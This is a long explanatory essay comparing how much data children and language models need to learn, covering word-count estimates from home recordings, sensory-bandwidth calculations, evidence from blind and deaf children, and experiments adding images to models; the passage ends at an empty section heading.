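# Human and machine sample efficiency as evidence about the brain's learning algorithm

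## The data gap and the argument drawn from it

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. People seem far more sample-efficient than artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and self-driving cars. A child learns to talk after hearing tens of millions of words, while a large language model trains on trillions. Many researchers conclude that the brain has a better method of learning than any engineers have found, and that machines could learn from much less data if someone worked out what it is. Others reply that the comparison is unfair because a child can see and touch what the words are about, has a brain that evolution shaped, and may go over each experience many times. The brain's method of learning might turn out to be unremarkable once these advantages are accounted for.

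### How a network learns, and how a brain may

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output from the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The weights are the network's parameters. They start out random, so an untrained network computes nothing useful.

A language model is a network that predicts text in tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and pieces of words, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss, a measure of its error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. A procedure called backpropagation then works out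 whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and training adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. This long first stage is called pretraining. In shorter stages that follow, the model is trained to imitate expert examples or is trained on tasks with checkable answers. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. A finished model can still learn a new task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but this changes only the activity passing through the network.

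A brain consists of neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses to one another across connections called synapses. The strength of a synapse can change with experience, and most neuroscientists take such changes to be the main physical basis of lasting learning. Synapses are therefore usually compared to a model's parameters, though the match is loose. Nobody has established the brain's learning rule, the procedure that determines which synapses change after an experience and by how much. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that the brain also minimises something like a loss, or rather many losses that differ between brain regions and change as a child develops. Two differences from the machine are less speculative. Genes lay out much of the brain's wiring before birth, so the brain does not start from random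 connections, and it keeps learning while it acts.

### What sample efficiency measures

A sample is one unit of experience, such as a word heard, an image seen, or an action taken in a game. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer samples to reach a given level of performance on a given task from a given starting point. The number of samples means little unless the level, task and starting point are all specified.

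A hypothetical example shows how much the starting point alone can matter. Two learners, Anna and Ben, practise telling birds apart. Anna's error rate is 10 divided by the number of birds she has seen, and Ben's is 20 divided by the number he has seen, so Anna learns twice as much from each bird. Now suppose that Ben has already spent years looking at other animals, which gives him a head start worth 150 birds.

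| New samples needed | To reach 10% error | To reach 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, starting from nothing | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ben, starting from nothing | 200 | 2,000 |
| Ben, with a head start worth 150 | 50 | 1,850 |

At 10% error Ben now looks twice as efficient as Anna, although he learns the same way as before. An observer who saw only the birds would conclude that his method was better. At 1% error Anna is ahead again, because a fixed head start matters less as the target gets stricter.

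In real comparisons too, the size of the data gap depends on the performance being matched. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) covers binding, the part of grammar that governs whom a word like "him" or "himself" can refer to. Models trained on 10 million words, an amount a four-year-old may have heard, did better than chance, as four-year-olds do. But models trained on 100 million words still agreed with the correct answer only about 75% of the time, while children reach 90% by the age of six. There is hardly any gap if the criterion is beating chance, but its size is unknown if the criterion is 90% agreement, because none of the models reached that level.

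The starting point for learning a new word changes a lot within one childhood. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a few years later the same child can hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank (2026) measured this acceleration in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, using parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of the child's age. An exponent of 1 would mean that every word heard counts the same, early or late. The fitted exponents ran from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their exponents were close to 1.

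Frank offers two kinds of explanation for the children's acceleration. One is that memory and processing speed mature, which makes the older child a different learner. The other is that the words a child already knows help it work out new ones, which gives the same learner a better starting point. His evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, so it cannot distinguish between them. The distinction matters for inferring the brain's learning algorithm from the result.

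A language model's sample efficiency depends on whether the count includes its pretraining data. Training one from random parameters takes trillions of tokens, but a pretrained model can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists this in-context learning among several like-for-like tests in which networks learn from small amounts of data roughly as well as people do.

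In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the machine-learning researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing its data, whether inherited or learned. Chollet counts priors because a designer can build in enough knowledge of one task for a system to score arbitrarily high on it, and the score then does not measure how well the system learns.

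### The gap in language, driving and games

The figures that people usually cite are these.

- **Language:** *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts a young child's exposure at roughly 10 million to 100 million words and the training text of many large models at 1 trillion to 10 trillion, a ratio of between ten thousand and a million.
- **Driving:** a teenager learns in about 20 hours of practice, and according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026 by the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, the companies Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data than that, even with the teenager's sixteen earlier years added in.
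- **Games:** DeepMind's program AlphaZero played some 40 million games of chess against itself, whereas a person who finished a game every waking hour for eighty years would play fewer than half a million.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, called the ratio in language the data gap and then estimated it at three to five orders of magnitude. None of these comparisons fully meets the conditions of the definition. AlphaZero's 40 million games took it to a level of play far above any that a person has reached with any number of games. A language model trains to predict the next token of text from every field and in many languages, which is a different task from a child's and in some respects a much larger one.

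### From the gap to the algorithm

Plenty of researchers cite the gap without concluding anything about the brain. Gu, in *More learning, less data*, takes it as a reason to look for models that learn more from less, since training on trillions of tokens is expensive and new text is running out. To get from there to a claim about how the brain works takes an argument with several steps:

1. People reach a given competence from far fewer samples than artificial networks do.
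2. The samples, and the competence, are of the same kind in both cases.
3. People do not start with a large advantage in knowledge.
4. The size of the brain's network does not account for the difference.
5. Extra processing of each sample does not account for it.

Therefore the brain's learning algorithm extracts more from each sample, and that, not its hardware, is its advantage.

This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of alternatives. The samples may not be alike, because people also learn from sight, sound, touch and conversation with adults who respond. The competence may not be alike either, because the tests differ. Frank noted in 2023 that experimenters give children simple tasks with a great deal of support and often give language models hard reasoning problems. Evolution and the years of ordinary life before any particular lesson count against the claim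 about knowledge. A larger network generally needs less data to reach the same loss, so the brain's very large number of synapses may explain some of the gap. The brain may also reactivate an experience many times, and so learn from one sample repeatedly.

Patel's essay is the fullest recent statement of the case, and it responds to three of these rival explanations. He argues that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network's parameters, that people born blind or deaf are no less intelligent for it, and that enlarging today's networks without limit would cut their need for data only about tenfold. He does not respond to the explanation based on repeated processing. He does remark that a student might work a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) attempts it hundreds or thousands of times, but this comparison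 leaves out any repeated processing in the student's brain.

He has a second answer to the evolutionary objection, which I think is better. If pretraining merely catches up with evolution, a model that has finished it should learn its next skill from as little data as an educated adult needs. Yet the Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes companies hiring hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and mark answers. This comparison is fairer to the machine because it starts later in both learners' development, but it doesn't settle how much the adult's earlier experience helped.

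Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a different argument to Patel in November 2025. He was willing to credit evolution with much of human vision, hearing and movement, because those abilities mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that explanation. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he reasoned, people may "have just better machine learning, period".

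The argument's weak point is the inference that because a skill is recent, people have no old priors that help them learn it. Chollet's list of the knowledge that people plausibly have from birth includes small numbers and simple addition, distance and direction, objects that persist, and agents that pursue goals. This knowledge gives a child a head start in arithmetic or geometry, even though no ancestor studied these subjects. It is harder to say how much it helps with programming, so Sutskever's argument remains somewhat persuasive there.

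### Algorithm and hardware

The conclusion depends on where one draws the line between hardware and algorithm. **Hardware** here means the number of connections a learner has, how fast they work and how much energy they use. **Algorithm** covers four things. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* gives three of them as the components that a network's designer specifies: the architecture (how units are arranged and connected), the objective, and the learning rule (how the parameters change to serve the objective). The fourth is the schedule of processing, meaning when and how often the learner goes over each experience.

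The number of synapses is part of the hardware, and their pattern is part of the algorithm. Repeated processing involves both, because the algorithm may schedule a hundred passes over one memory, but the hardware must provide enough computation to carry them out. If an ordinary network could match people just by going over its data more often, the brain's advantage would lie in how much it computes per sample, and there would be no reason to think its learning rule gets more out of each pass. The argument therefore needs its premise about extra processing.

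Inherited knowledge is part of the starting point, not hardware or algorithm in this sense. But people also inherit ways of learning, such as an expectation that events have causes and that things move continuously. Chollet would not correct for these, because he considers them the intelligence being measured. He also admits that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is partly a matter of choice. The brain's circuits for navigating a flat space, for example, could count as either knowledge about the world or a specialised way of learning. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the newborn brain and still disagree over whether humans start with a large advantage in knowledge.

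"Better" is also ambiguous. The essay on catapulting cites a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". Hinton was thinking of how much the model knows with perhaps a hundredth of the brain's connections. An algorithm can be very good at packing knowledge into few connections and poor at learning from few samples, so his remark does not contradict the argument above. But it does show that we can't infer that an algorithm is better from the fact that it learns from less data, unless we say which resource it is supposed to use efficiently.

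Sutskever also allowed for a hardware explanation. Neurons may do more computation than people think, he said, in which case counting synapses would understate the brain's size.

The rival explanations are not mutually exclusive, as Frank said of his own candidates in 2023. Suppose that the data gap is a hundred-thousandfold, and that richer data, inherited knowledge and network size each account for a factor of ten. The algorithm would then have to account for the remaining factor of a hundred, which is still large but only a thousandth of the original gap. The real factors may not be independent, however. A bigger network might gain more from replaying the same experience, and richer data might be of little use to a learner without the priors to interpret it. An experiment that adds video to a small, randomly initialised network could therefore find almost no benefit, and that result would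 be weak evidence about how much sight helps a child learn.

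## Counting the words a child hears and a model reads

The data gap is a ratio of two estimates, because nobody has recorded every word that one person hears from birth to adulthood, and many companies keep the size of their training text secret. Published figures for the gap range from about a thousandfold to about a millionfold, almost entirely because they compare different people and different models.

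### Recording children at home

The best-known count of the words children hear is Hart and Risley's, from 1995. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* describes how trained researchers visited 42 families for an hour a month over 28 months, starting when the child was nine months old, and followed the child with a tape recorder. Hart and Risley scaled each hour up to a 14-hour day and projected that by age four a child in a poor family would have heard 30 million fewer words than a child of professional parents. But the poorest group had only six children. The visits also tended to fall in the early evening, when families talk more than usual, so the scaling probably inflated the totals.

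In newer studies, the child wears a small recorder in a chest pocket for 12 to 16 hours. Software called LENA sorts the sound into nearby adults, the child, other children, television, noise and silence. It uses the vowels and consonants in clear stretches of adult speech to estimate how many words the adults spoke. LENA doesn't recognise the words themselves, so it counts the words in a bedtime story and an adult's phone call in the same way.

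Across 70 hours of audio also transcribed by hand, LENA's word total was only 2% too low. Its counts are less reliable over short stretches. *Predicting developmental outcomes in middle childhood from early life language and parenting* reports a correlation of 0.79 between LENA's counts and those from transcripts of 64 five-minute excerpts. In *What Do North American Babies Hear?*, Bergelson, Casillas and colleagues (2019) had annotators listen to thousands of clips that LENA had labelled as a man or a woman speaking. The annotators disagreed with the label for 22% of the clips.

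In the Denver area, 329 families made more than 3,000 usable recordings of this kind, each 12 hours long. The children were 2 to 48 months old and heard about 12,300 adult words a day on average. This average hardly changed between five months and four years, so it is reasonable to extrapolate to about 4.5 million words a year, or 22 million by the age of five. Children whose mothers had degrees heard about 4 million more words by age four than those whose mothers had the least schooling. Hart and Risley's gap of 30 million words appears only when the most talkative 2% of homes are compared with the quietest 2%.

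Among 84 two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World*, the daily count of adult words ranged from 4,228 to 34,418, with a mean of 17,267. Recordings made a month apart in the same Denver homes correlated at only 0.44, so some of this spread reflects differences between days rather than between homes.

Another approach is to record a single child in great detail. *Predicting the birth of a spoken word* (Roy, Frank and colleagues, 2015) used audio and video from one family's home. According to *The birth of a word*, the transcripts from the child's 9th to 24th month contain more than 8 million words, or roughly half a million a month, including the child's own speech.

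Most of these families live in rich countries, where adults talk to babies a lot. Day-long recordings also exist from a rural Tseltal-speaking Mayan community in southern Mexico and a remote island community in Papua New Guinea, and *ALICE*, a free program for counting words in such recordings, has been tested on both. Tseltal adults rarely speak to infants, but Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, found that Tseltal infants know common nouns and greetings, and that they could have learned the greetings only by overhearing other people.

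This affects which words to count. In an interview for Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that a 16-month-old has heard about 15 million words, but he added that this includes everything, even the parents' talk about the credit card bill, and that a baby can probably learn from much less of it. In the North American homes that Bergelson and colleagues studied, 65% of the adult speech sounded as if it was meant for a child, so leaving out the rest would cut a child's total by about a third. The evidence from Tseltal infants suggests counting the rest too. The choice changes the data gap by a factor of only about 1.5.

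### From a day to a lifetime

Frank used measurements like these to estimate rough upper and lower bounds. The upper bound is a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and about 200 million by twenty. He then adds reading. Someone who reads two or three 100,000-word books a week takes in about 10 million words a year, so after 10 to 15 years of this a literate 20-year-old may have met 400 million words in all. The lower bound is 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five and about 30 million by twenty, without any reading.

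The lower bound has weaker support than its place in the literature suggests. Frank cites Bergelson and colleagues for it, but they measured minutes of speech, sampled only stretches in which adults were already talking, and warned that the method could not give rates for a whole day. The 84 homes mentioned above are better evidence. The quietest had 4,228 words a day, or about 127,000 a month, and the most talkative had 34,418 a day, or about 1.03 million a month. These monthly totals are very close to Frank's two bounds, and the Denver average of about 370,000 words a month falls between them.

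Other estimates are much higher. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the Denver recordings and estimate that a child is exposed to between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. Extending the Denver average to age 13 gives 58 million. The recordings stop at age four, so school, friends and books might plausibly bring the total past 100 million. A billion is not plausible, because the child would have to hear or read about 220 words a minute, nonstop, for 16 hours every day.

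### What a model reads

Developers measure training text in tokens. Frank gave half a trillion for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and about a trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022). A leak suggested 3.6 trillion for one company's later model. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 1 trillion to 10 trillion words for modern models, the range quoted earlier. Mayer Martins and colleagues also arrive at about 10 trillion words, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for the most advanced models, without citing a source.

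A common rule of thumb for English is that four tokens equal three words, so GPT-3's half a trillion tokens come to about 375 billion words. The rule works less well for computer code and many other languages, but an error of a third hardly matters when the ratio of the model's words to a child's is in the thousands.

Whether repetitions are counted can matter more. Mayer Martins and colleagues describe a small model as having 1,000 million words of pretraining because it went through 100 million words ten times. A child's total includes every spoken repetition of a word but cannot include silent rehearsal in the child's head. For a fair comparison, the model's total should therefore count each text once.

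The table divides three amounts of training text by three of Frank's totals for people.

| Words met by a person | GPT-3: 375 billion words | Recent model: 10 trillion words | 100 trillion tokens: 75 trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, quiet home: 6 million | 63,000 | 1.7 million | 12.5 million |
| Five-year-old, talkative home: 60 million | 6,300 | 170,000 | 1.3 million |
| Literate 20-year-old: 400 million | 940 | 25,000 | 190,000 |

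Frank's smallest estimate of the gap, about three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000), compares GPT-3 with a 20-year-old who reads constantly. His *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (2025) describes a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude and sometimes as much as six. Reaching six requires comparing a young child with a recent model. Patel's "close to a million fold" in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay comes from the top of his own range. He assumes 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Dividing 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens by that gives a ratio of 50,000 to 500,000.

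The ratio of the words a model reads to the words a person hears can vary by a factor of 67 depending on the person and by a factor of 200 depending on the model. Doubling a model's training text would double the ratio without changing the efficiency of the learning algorithm. The ratio has grown at least twentyfold since GPT-3, mostly because developers have trained models on more text.

### Exposure and need

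The table compares how many words each learner received, but sample efficiency depends on how many a learner needs, and people may hear far more than they need. Frank points out that a child from a quiet home can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. In the Denver recordings, adult word counts explained at most 8% of the variation in children's language test scores, though a single noisy measure of input would give a low figure even if input mattered a lot. If a tenth of the usual amount is enough, the child's word count should come from a quiet home, which would make the ratio of model words to child words larger.

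The same reasoning applies to models, where it makes the ratio smaller. A developer who trains on 10 trillion words wants a model that can write software, summarise contracts and converse in dozens of languages. Producing a model with a five-year-old's grammar takes less text.

### What the extra text buys

A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, knows far more facts and languages than any person, so some of its training text goes toward breadth. Ten trillion words is as much as 25,000 people would encounter, even if each read as much as Frank's literate 20-year-old. Breadth would explain the whole ratio if those people had each learned entirely different things and the model knew all of them, but people's knowledge overlaps heavily, so the model surely knows much less than 25,000 times what one person does.

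That doesn't fully answer the objection, because learning a broad range of facts may take more text than it seems to. To meet a rare fact once, a model may have to read an enormous amount of ordinary text that mostly repeats what it has already learned, whereas a person can look the fact up. On this view, the model needs so much data partly because it reads whatever the web contains, and the same algorithm would look more efficient with more selective training text.

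Text also teaches some kinds of knowledge much faster than others. Feng and colleagues trained small models on the transcribed speech of 20 families, about 2.8 million tokens in all. One model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, but it scored only 50.1% on a similar test of everyday knowledge about the world. The transcripts hold fewer words than even a quiet home provides in five years, so the result doesn't show that a child's amount of text is too little to teach such knowledge. It does suggest that no single ratio applies to all of "language", since grammar scores improved with more speech while world knowledge scores did not.

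The psychologists Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult has learned about 1.5 megabytes of information about a language, nearly all of it the meanings of words. That is about 12 million bits, where one bit is the information in the outcome of a coin toss. An adult who had met 400 million words by the age of 20 would have retained about 0.03 bits per word, or 0.4 bits per word at the lower bound of 30 million words. An ordinary word in a sentence usually carries several bits of information, so people take in much more information than they need to retain. Learning a language from so few words is therefore not a paradox, although the estimate doesn't explain how a learner finds the right 12 million bits.

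The 1.5-megabyte figure covers only knowledge of a language, not what the person knows about history, cooking or other people. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, hundreds of thousands of times as much. No one knows how much of that space holds useful knowledge, but a model with so much room can learn a great deal besides a language.

### Different tests

Experimenters give children easier tasks with more support, which makes children look better than they would on a model's test. Other choices help the model. For example, the grammar test that Feng and colleagues used only requires the model to give one of two sentences a higher probability, so the model doesn't have to produce any language or understand instructions.

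To close this gap in testing, researchers have built tests that both children and models can take. Frank mentions MEWL, a set of word-learning problems, and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which tests expectations about how other people behave. He notes that such comparisons are difficult because most experiments on young children use pictures, toys and gestures, which a text-only model can't take as input, and because a model may have seen the test questions in its training data.

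Frank expected a gap to remain even with matched tests, because adults pass most of the tests given to language models after encountering far less language. The argument was stronger when he made it, citing the tests in the 2020 GPT-3 paper. It would be hard to find one person who could pass today's hardest tests in mathematics, law and medicine. The argument still applies to the many tasks that ordinary adults do well, such as following unfamiliar instructions. But measuring the gap on those tasks would require knowing how much text the smallest competent model needed, rather than the size of a frontier model's training set.

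### Choosing the ratio

The raw ratio is the right one for claims about the cost of training or the supply of text, because the developer has to pay for every token, whether it teaches grammar or trivia. A current model trains on at least 25,000 times as much language as a literate 20-year-old has heard and read.

Claims about how children learn grammar should compare the number of words children have heard by the age they pass a test with the number the smallest successful model needs to pass the same test. On the binding test from the previous section, the ratio of these numbers was close to 1 when passing meant beating chance. The ratio of a million is not relevant to how children learn grammar, because it compares a child who cannot yet read with a system that can answer university exams.

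The argument about the brain's algorithm needs a comparison between general abilities, so an adult is a better choice than a child. A model with 10 trillion words of training text gets 25,000 times as many words as Frank's literate 20-year-old. The ratio is about 110,000 for someone who hears words at the Denver average rate until age 20 and never reads. Both ratios include the text that goes toward the model's breadth, and nobody has measured that share. If breadth accounted for a factor of 100, other explanations would have to account for the remaining factor of 250 to 1,100.

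## Whether sight, sound and touch make up the difference

The data gap is measured only in words, but a child learning the word "cup" can also see the cup, pick it up and drop it, which a language model trained on text cannot do. If a child's senses supplied as much useful data as a model's training text, people and models would be learning from similar amounts of data, and the gap in words would not be evidence that the brain has a better algorithm.

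### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun, who pioneered the networks that recognise images, gave the best-known version of this argument in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. The two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, and he assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1,150 terabytes. LeCun compared this with a language model's training text of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. On these figures the child has taken in about 57 times as much data as the model.

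The figure of 10 bytes a second is much too high. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from the guinea pig retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve, while showing the retina short films of natural motion, each repeated 60 to 100 times. Variation in a cell's response to the same film was noise, so they subtracted it from the total variation to get the information the cell conveyed. The average was 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. This adds up to about 875,000 bits a second for the animal's 100,000 fibres, and a human eye, with about a million fibres, would send roughly 10 million. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives other measurements for rabbits and guinea pigs, ranging from about 2 to 21 bits a second per cell.

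A LessWrong reply to Steven Byrnes, who thinks the brain's algorithm is far better than any in use, repeats LeCun's calculation with 10 bits per fibre. It counts two eyes as 1.2 times one eye, since both see nearly the same scene. It also updates the amount of text to 40 trillion tokens, the largest training set it lists for an open model, or 80 terabytes at 2 bytes per token. Because English is predictable, the post estimates that each token holds only about 4 bits of information, or 20 terabytes for the whole text. The table gives the post's ratios for a 12-year-old and the same calculation for a four-year-old.

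| Visual data divided by text | Age 4 | Age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figures for both | 57 | 170 |
| LeCun's vision, 40 trillion tokens of text | 14 | 43 |
| Koch's rate, text as stored | 1.1 | 4 |
| Koch's rate, text as information | 4.3 | 15 |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it measures information on both sides. It still overstates the visual data, because Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, though they warned that neighbouring cells carry some of the same information.

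LeCun now makes a smaller claim than he did in 2024. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now says a four-year-old has seen about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text on the internet. His earlier calculation gives the same total if each optic nerve fibre carries one byte a second.

The other senses probably don't change the total's order of magnitude. The LessWrong post includes a guess that they double it. The forum estimate *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* has them adding only about 3%, but its totals are far too high because it counts receptors instead of the nerve fibres leading to the brain.

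### Why raw bits are not samples

Most of what the eye sends is redundant, meaning the brain could have predicted it from earlier input. Gwern's essay on catapulting gives the example of sitting in a room staring at a computer screen. The optic nerve carries millions of bits every second, but almost all of them are predictable.

A standard formula shows how quickly redundancy reduces the value of a large sample. If a learner estimates an average from n observations, and every pair has a correlation of r, the estimate is only as accurate as one from n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent observations. A child who spends an hour in a kitchen and shifts its gaze three times a second makes 10,800 glances. If r is 0.1, they are worth about 10 independent ones, and a second hour in the same kitchen adds almost nothing.

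The right correlation depends on what the child is learning. For learning what kitchens look like, that hour is close to a single sample. The same glances may be much more useful for learning how a cup's outline changes as the child walks around it. So no single rate converts hours of sight into words of text. Web text is repetitive too, though the estimate of 4 bits per token already accounts for the predictability of ordinary English.

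The brain also discards much of the visual signal before it reaches the cortex. *The restless brain* estimates that only about a million bits a second leave the retina, a tenth of Koch's figure, and that 10,000 a second reach the input layer of the visual cortex. At that last rate, a 12-year-old would have received about 250 gigabytes, or one eightieth of the information in the model's text. Using Koch's figure for the optic nerve, the child would have received 15 times as much information as the model.

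In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel counts sensory input in tokens, as a model that takes in images would, and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of them by adulthood. He doesn't show how he got this figure. A total of 100 billion by age 18 is about 260 tokens per waking second. The essay on catapulting puts an image at a few hundred to a thousand tokens, so this rate is equivalent to about one image per second or less. The total is also 500 times the 200 million words Patel allows a person, so including it would cut his 50,000- to 500,000-fold gap to between 100- and 1,000-fold. If a person learned as much from a sensory token as from a word, sensory data would explain about half of the language gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

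### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people use almost none of what they sense. The light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but they estimate that a person's behaviour conveys far less. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and English carries about 1 bit per character, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. Memory contests and video games give similar rates, and the highest estimates, for reading and for recognising objects, are 30 to 50 bits a second.

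At 10 bits a second, a person who lived for a hundred years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. A 12-year-old would have taken in about 250 megabytes while awake, and the model's text contains 80,000 times as much information. If 10 bits a second is the right rate for learning, the sensory advantage disappears.

The estimated rate may not be the right one for learning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure covers only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. Learning isn't limited to such distinctions, since an experience could alter synapses without affecting any choice the person makes at the time. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a related objection in The New York Times (2024). He accepted the estimate for conscious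 tasks, but said that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would raise the rate enormously.

Zheng and Meister reply to the point about unconscious learning with a classic experiment on kittens. Experimenters raised the kittens among vertical stripes, so the edges they saw covered about 40 degrees of orientations instead of the usual 180. The wiring of their visual cortex changed, but even learning the new range perfectly would have given a kitten only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information.

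This reply is about how much the kitten ended up knowing, but sample efficiency depends on how much it had to see to learn it. A fact that can be written down in 2 bits may take thousands of glances to learn. The example also concerns a very simple property of images. Learning what dogs look like, or that a cup falls when pushed off a table, presumably takes more than 2 bits, and Zheng and Meister give no estimate for such knowledge.

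### Children who cannot see or hear

People who lack a sense provide a test that doesn't depend on counting bits. Byrnes thinks more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he says he didn't check the figure and that the method of calculation is controversial. If the volume of sensory data explained how children learn language from so few words, children born blind should learn it far more slowly.

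Blind children learn language only a little more slowly than sighted children. In 2024 Erin Campbell and colleagues published vocabulary reports from the parents of 40 children born blind, who were two years old on average, and compared them with reports on 6,574 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though they varied a great deal, and they said much the same kinds of words. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed three blind children for their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, and found that the children's language was within the normal range by about the age of three. One of them, Kelli, had a sensible meaning for "look". When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads.

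Studies of deaf children can separate the effects of losing a sense from the effects of losing language. Naomi Caselli and colleagues (2021) studied 78 deaf children of hearing parents who were learning American Sign Language. Among those who began by six months of age, vocabulary grew at the rate expected for their age, judged against 104 deaf children of deaf, signing parents. A child who never hears speech can therefore learn a language on schedule through sight.

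Children who get no usable language early on do worse at grammar and at reasoning about other people's beliefs, even though they can see and touch everything around them. Elissa Newport (1990) tested 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for at least 30 years and had started learning it at birth, between the ages of four and six, or after twelve. The later they had started, the worse they did on the signs' internal grammar, although all three groups handled basic word order well. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) gave 176 deaf children, aged about four to eight, tasks about what other people know and falsely believe. Deaf children of deaf parents did as well as hearing children, but those with hearing parents, who typically had delayed language, were behind.

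These results complicate two common arguments from disability. The catapulting essay observes that deaf and blind people often do much worse on language tasks but have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Evidence from early signers suggests that deaf people do worse mainly because they get access to language late, not because they cannot hear. Patel argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are still fully intelligent. But a child with signing parents may see as much language as a hearing child hears, so the example shows less than he claims about how little language a person needs.

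Deafblind people come closest to losing all of this sensory input. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began to learn language by touch when she was six, and later graduated from college. Her case shows that a person can acquire language and a great deal of knowledge mostly by touch. It is weaker evidence about learning without ever having seen or heard, because she had done both for a year and a half. People who are deafblind from birth often acquire much less language, but the illnesses that cause the condition, such as rubella during pregnancy, often damage the brain too.

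Together, the cases rule out the quantity of visual data as the reason children learn language quickly, but they don't rule out a large contribution from the senses in general. If Byrnes's guess is right, a blind 12-year-old has still received about 3 terabytes of sensory data, 1% of about 300 terabytes. The roughly 58 million words the child would have heard at the Denver rate contain about 40 megabytes of information. Blind children can also handle objects, move about and talk with people who respond to them, and these experiences may matter more than their share of the data suggests. Because their ancestors could see, blind children may inherit some knowledge of space that normally works together with vision.

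### Adding images to language models

Researchers can test what sight contributes more directly by training two similar models on the same text and giving pictures to only one. Tian Yun, Chen Sun and Ellie Pavlick did this in 2021 with models trained on captions, some with the matching images or video. On tests of what the models knew about words and the physical world, those trained with images or video did not significantly outperform the others.

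Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas (2023) varied the amount of training data and found that pictures helped their models learn word meanings from less text. The benefit appeared almost only when there was little text, and adding richer text sometimes cancelled it. Children also get little text, so this is the relevant condition for comparing them with models. But a modest gain in word meanings explains very little of the gap in training data between children and models, which is several orders of magnitude. BabyLM, a competition for models trained on a child's amount of text, also has a track for models that learn from images.

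Larger models give a similar impression. According to the catapulting essay, adding other kinds of data has not much changed the exponents of scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data. If pictures made each word much more informative, the loss should fall faster as text is added. The essay also notes that it is easy to connect an image-processing network to a language model trained only on text, which suggests that text already conveys much of what images would teach. It adds that training on robot data has so far not helped with other tasks, whereas pretraining on text has helped robots considerably.

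All of this evidence comes from current training methods, and the visual data in the smaller experiments was mostly photographs or video clips with captions. A toddler who hears "cup" has usually watched the cup move from the shelf to the table, and can reach for it while the adult is still talking.

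## Choosing what to learn and learning from other people

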